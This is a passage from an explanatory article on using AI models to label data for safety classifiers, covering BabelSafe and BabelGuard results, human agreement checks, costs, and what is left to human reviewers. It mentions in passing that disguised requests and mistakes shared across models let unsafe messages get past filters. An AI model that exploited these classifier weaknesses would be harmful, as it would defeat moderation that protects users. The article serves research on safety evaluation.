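OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, as does BabelGuard-7B, the larger of the two classifiers that Zhao and colleagues trained. BabelGuard-7B reports whether a text is unsafe, which of the supplied rules it breaks, and why. The table gives F1 scores on the BabelSafe test and includes Qwen3Guard, a classifier with fixed categories of harm, for comparison.

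| Classifier | Receives the rule | Simple requests | Disguised requests | Chatbot responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | No | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Yes | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| BabelGuard-7B | No | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| BabelGuard-7B | Yes | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The second row is the best evidence that a written rule can replace new training labels. On the disguised requests, gpt-oss-safeguard did almost as well as BabelGuard-7B, even though BabelGuard-7B had trained on requests written for the same rules and gpt-oss-safeguard had not. Qwen3Guard probably did so badly because many of the rules fell outside its categories.

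Even when given the rule, BabelGuard-7B caught only 49% of the unsafe responses in the hardest cases. Zhao and colleagues also tested an update by withholding 10% of the rules and adding them in a second round of training. The classifier then did as well on the new rules as on the old ones, but that round used new, machine-made labelled examples. They consider applying an entirely unfamiliar set of regulations an open problem. A developer who changes a rule may therefore need no new training labels, but still needs new test labels to check whether the classifier applies the changed rule correctly.

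Policy-reading classifiers also have to process the rules with every message, which takes computing time. A busy service may prefer to use a large model to label examples under the new policy and then train a small classifier on them, although this takes longer to set up.

### AI labels checked by people

To check their labels, Zhao and colleagues hired native speakers on Prolific at $12 an hour. For each language setting, ten people judged each of 80 examples, with the relevant rule shown. On average, 81.6% of their judgements matched the dataset's labels. The figure was 88.1% for simple requests, 82.8% for disguised requests and for requests with an added attack, and 72.6% for chatbot responses, which the researchers had placed near the boundary of each rule.

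Taking the majority of the ten judgements raised the match with the dataset's labels on responses to 82.7%, so some of the individual mismatches were scattered mistakes that voting removed. If all of them had been scattered mistakes, and every response had been equally difficult, the majority would have matched about 89% of the time. For about 45 of the 260 responses, at least five of the ten people disagreed with the dataset's label. At least four of the five models had agreed on these responses too, so agreement among models did not guarantee that people would agree with them.

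*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used one AI labeller, GPT-4o, to sort 60,000 chatbot responses in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of the responses under guidelines that mirrored the model's instructions. Kappa was about 0.64 between GPT-4o and the annotators, and 0.67 among the annotators. By this measure, replacing one annotator with GPT-4o would have made little difference to agreement.

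It might still make a difference in particular languages. When the same chatbot was given the same prompt in 12 languages, GPT-4o assigned the same safety label in all 12 only 12.8% of the time. The chatbots may have responded differently in each language, or GPT-4o may have understood some languages less well than others. A developer would need enough human labels in each language to tell these explanations apart.

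### Why matching people is not the same as being right

These checks measure how closely an AI labeller agrees with the people who did the checking. Every disagreement counts as an error by the AI, so the checks cannot show that it labels better than those people.

Scoring models by how often they match human labels can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. If human labels are right on 80% of comments, a model that is right on 95%, with mistakes unrelated to the people's, will match only 77% of the labels. Another model that has learned the people's habits, including their mistakes, might match 90%. It can be right on at most 90% of comments, and only if it is correct every time it disagrees with the labels. A model that copied every human label, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

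In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two blog posts a man had written. The researchers knew the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender. People were right 60% of the time, while a model using labels it had generated itself was right about 80% of the time. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to the people's, the two would have agreed on only 56% of the pairs, and a requester who treated the human labels as correct would have rejected the more accurate model.

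Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, add that people and models often answer different questions. For one popular set of human ratings, annotators compared five summaries at a time and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. Researchers who later used these ratings to test AI judges gave the models other definitions of fluency, or none, and scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. These differences make a high correlation between the human and model scores hard to interpret.

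When a model and a crowd worker disagree, either may be wrong, or the text and policy may allow both answers. To find out which, a requester can plant known flaws in the text, or ask specialists to settle disagreements without telling them which label came from the model. These checks work for prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, a model cannot be more correct than the annotators as a group, although it may predict their average better than a single annotator would.

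### Savings and shared mistakes

Labelling each of the 115,737 Wikipedia comments once would cost about $350 with AI, at the 2023 price that Gilardi and colleagues paid, and about $2,600 with crowd workers, at Prolific's minimum rate. Long policies make AI labels more expensive, but a developer can run many copies of a model at once and relabel everything when a rule changes.

AI labels are consistent only while the model and its instructions stay the same. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites research in which minor changes to a prompt shifted the labels. The five AI labellers that Oesterling and colleagues tested often disagreed about texts that came without detailed guidelines. A developer who relies on one model will not see this disagreement, and may take its interpretation for the only possible one.

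Using a model also spares people from reading threats and abuse, which is probably the strongest ethical argument for it. The benefit is only partial, because crowd workers wrote the attacks that Anthropic's constitutional method depended on. If a developer automates only the easy cases, the people who label the rest will read less in total but may have fewer harmless comments between the disturbing ones.

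However, Kohli's estimates suggest that models tend to share mistakes more than people do. Requiring four out of five models to agree, as in BabelSafe, removes examples that divide the models but keeps those they all misjudge. A smaller classifier trained on the labels will learn these shared mistakes. If competing developers use the same few models as labellers, a message that gets past one company's filter may get past the others too.

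AI labellers also provide a narrower range of opinion than crowd workers. A hundred annotators may include someone who recognises an insult aimed at their own community, but running one model a hundred times mostly produces the same answer. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who always prefers poems that mention the sun, a preference that a model could not guess. Their method, which looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, did no better than chance at identifying the poems this reader would prefer. A single written rule would have solved the problem, but writing it would have required asking the reader what they preferred.

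Using the same model at several stages makes an AI labeller's mistakes harder to notice. GPT-5 extracted BabelSafe's rules, helped label its examples, wrote the explanations that BabelGuard-7B learned from, and was one of three models that graded BabelGuard-7B's own explanations. If GPT-5 misunderstood a rule, it could have made the same mistake at every stage. The researchers had legal professionals check samples of the rules and native speakers check samples of the labels, which could have caught some of these mistakes.

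Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, also used their method to label 5,000 comparisons between responses. They trained one assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with these labels and another with "production-grade human labels". The two did about equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from a preference model for Claude 4 Opus, another Anthropic model, rather than from people.

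The experiment also shows that Anthropic still had production-quality human labels in 2025. Nvidia used in-house annotators for the images in its Nemotron 3.5 safety data in 2026. These examples don't show what share of a developer's safety labels is human, so it is unclear how far companies have replaced human labellers with AI.

### The work left to people

Someone still has to decide what the policy should be, and writing it clearly helps both people and models. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one task's instructions to include explicit rules for mixed cases, the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, although two small ones did worse with the longer text. Anthropic's researchers chose the principles for *Constitutional AI* in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.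 A mistake in a set of ten principles affects every label, so people's time may be better spent on the policy than on labelling thousands of easy examples.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement among models to choose which texts people review. They base this on the tasks where the students agreed most, in which two models picked at random disagreed about 8% of the time on texts that the students labelled unanimously and 25% of the time on texts that divided them. BabelSafe excludes examples on which models disagreed, which makes its labels cleaner but removes some of the cases a classifier most needs to learn.

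In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained three small classifiers on part of an existing safety dataset. They then selected prompts from the rest that the classifiers, on average, rated 35–65% likely to be harmful. Six university students labelled only these prompts, after practising on 30 shared ones. For each prompt they also wrote a sentence describing what the user wanted, such as "Get ways to insult someone". The final data had 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. At the median of 57 seconds per annotation, this is about 27 hours of work.

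The students' labels matched the dataset's original, automated ones on 72.5% of the prompts. Their kappa with one another was only 0.55, so their labels were an imperfect standard, but they still seemed useful. A classifier trained on these prompts with the original labels had an average F1 of 0.800 across five other tests. Using the students' labels instead raised this to 0.811, and adding the students' descriptions raised it to 0.822. The first gain could be chance, since the margin of error on similar averages was about ±0.012. The full gain is more convincing, and suggests that people can add more by explaining a hard case than by just labelling it.

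If people review only the cases a model is uncertain about, its confident mistakes go uncorrected. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A language model labels each discussion between programmers and scores its tone and dynamics. A second model, trained on earlier human labels, uses those scores to predict whether the first is wrong, and people decide the cases it flags. The second model can flag even a confident label, but only if the mistake resembles those in its training data.

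Finding new kinds of mistakes requires auditing cases that no model has flagged. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) took the majority vote of several models on harmful posts about US elections, then had crowd workers check a random sample. The auditors should include people from the groups and places the policy affects, and a requester who wants independent opinions should not show them the model's label first.

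Random audits are less effective when harm is rare. Suppose 0.9% of comments are attacks, as on Wikipedia, and an AI labeller misses one attack in five. A random sample of 1,000 comments that the labeller marked harmless would contain only about two missed attacks. Auditors can find more by reading comments that users have reported or by using adversarial collection.
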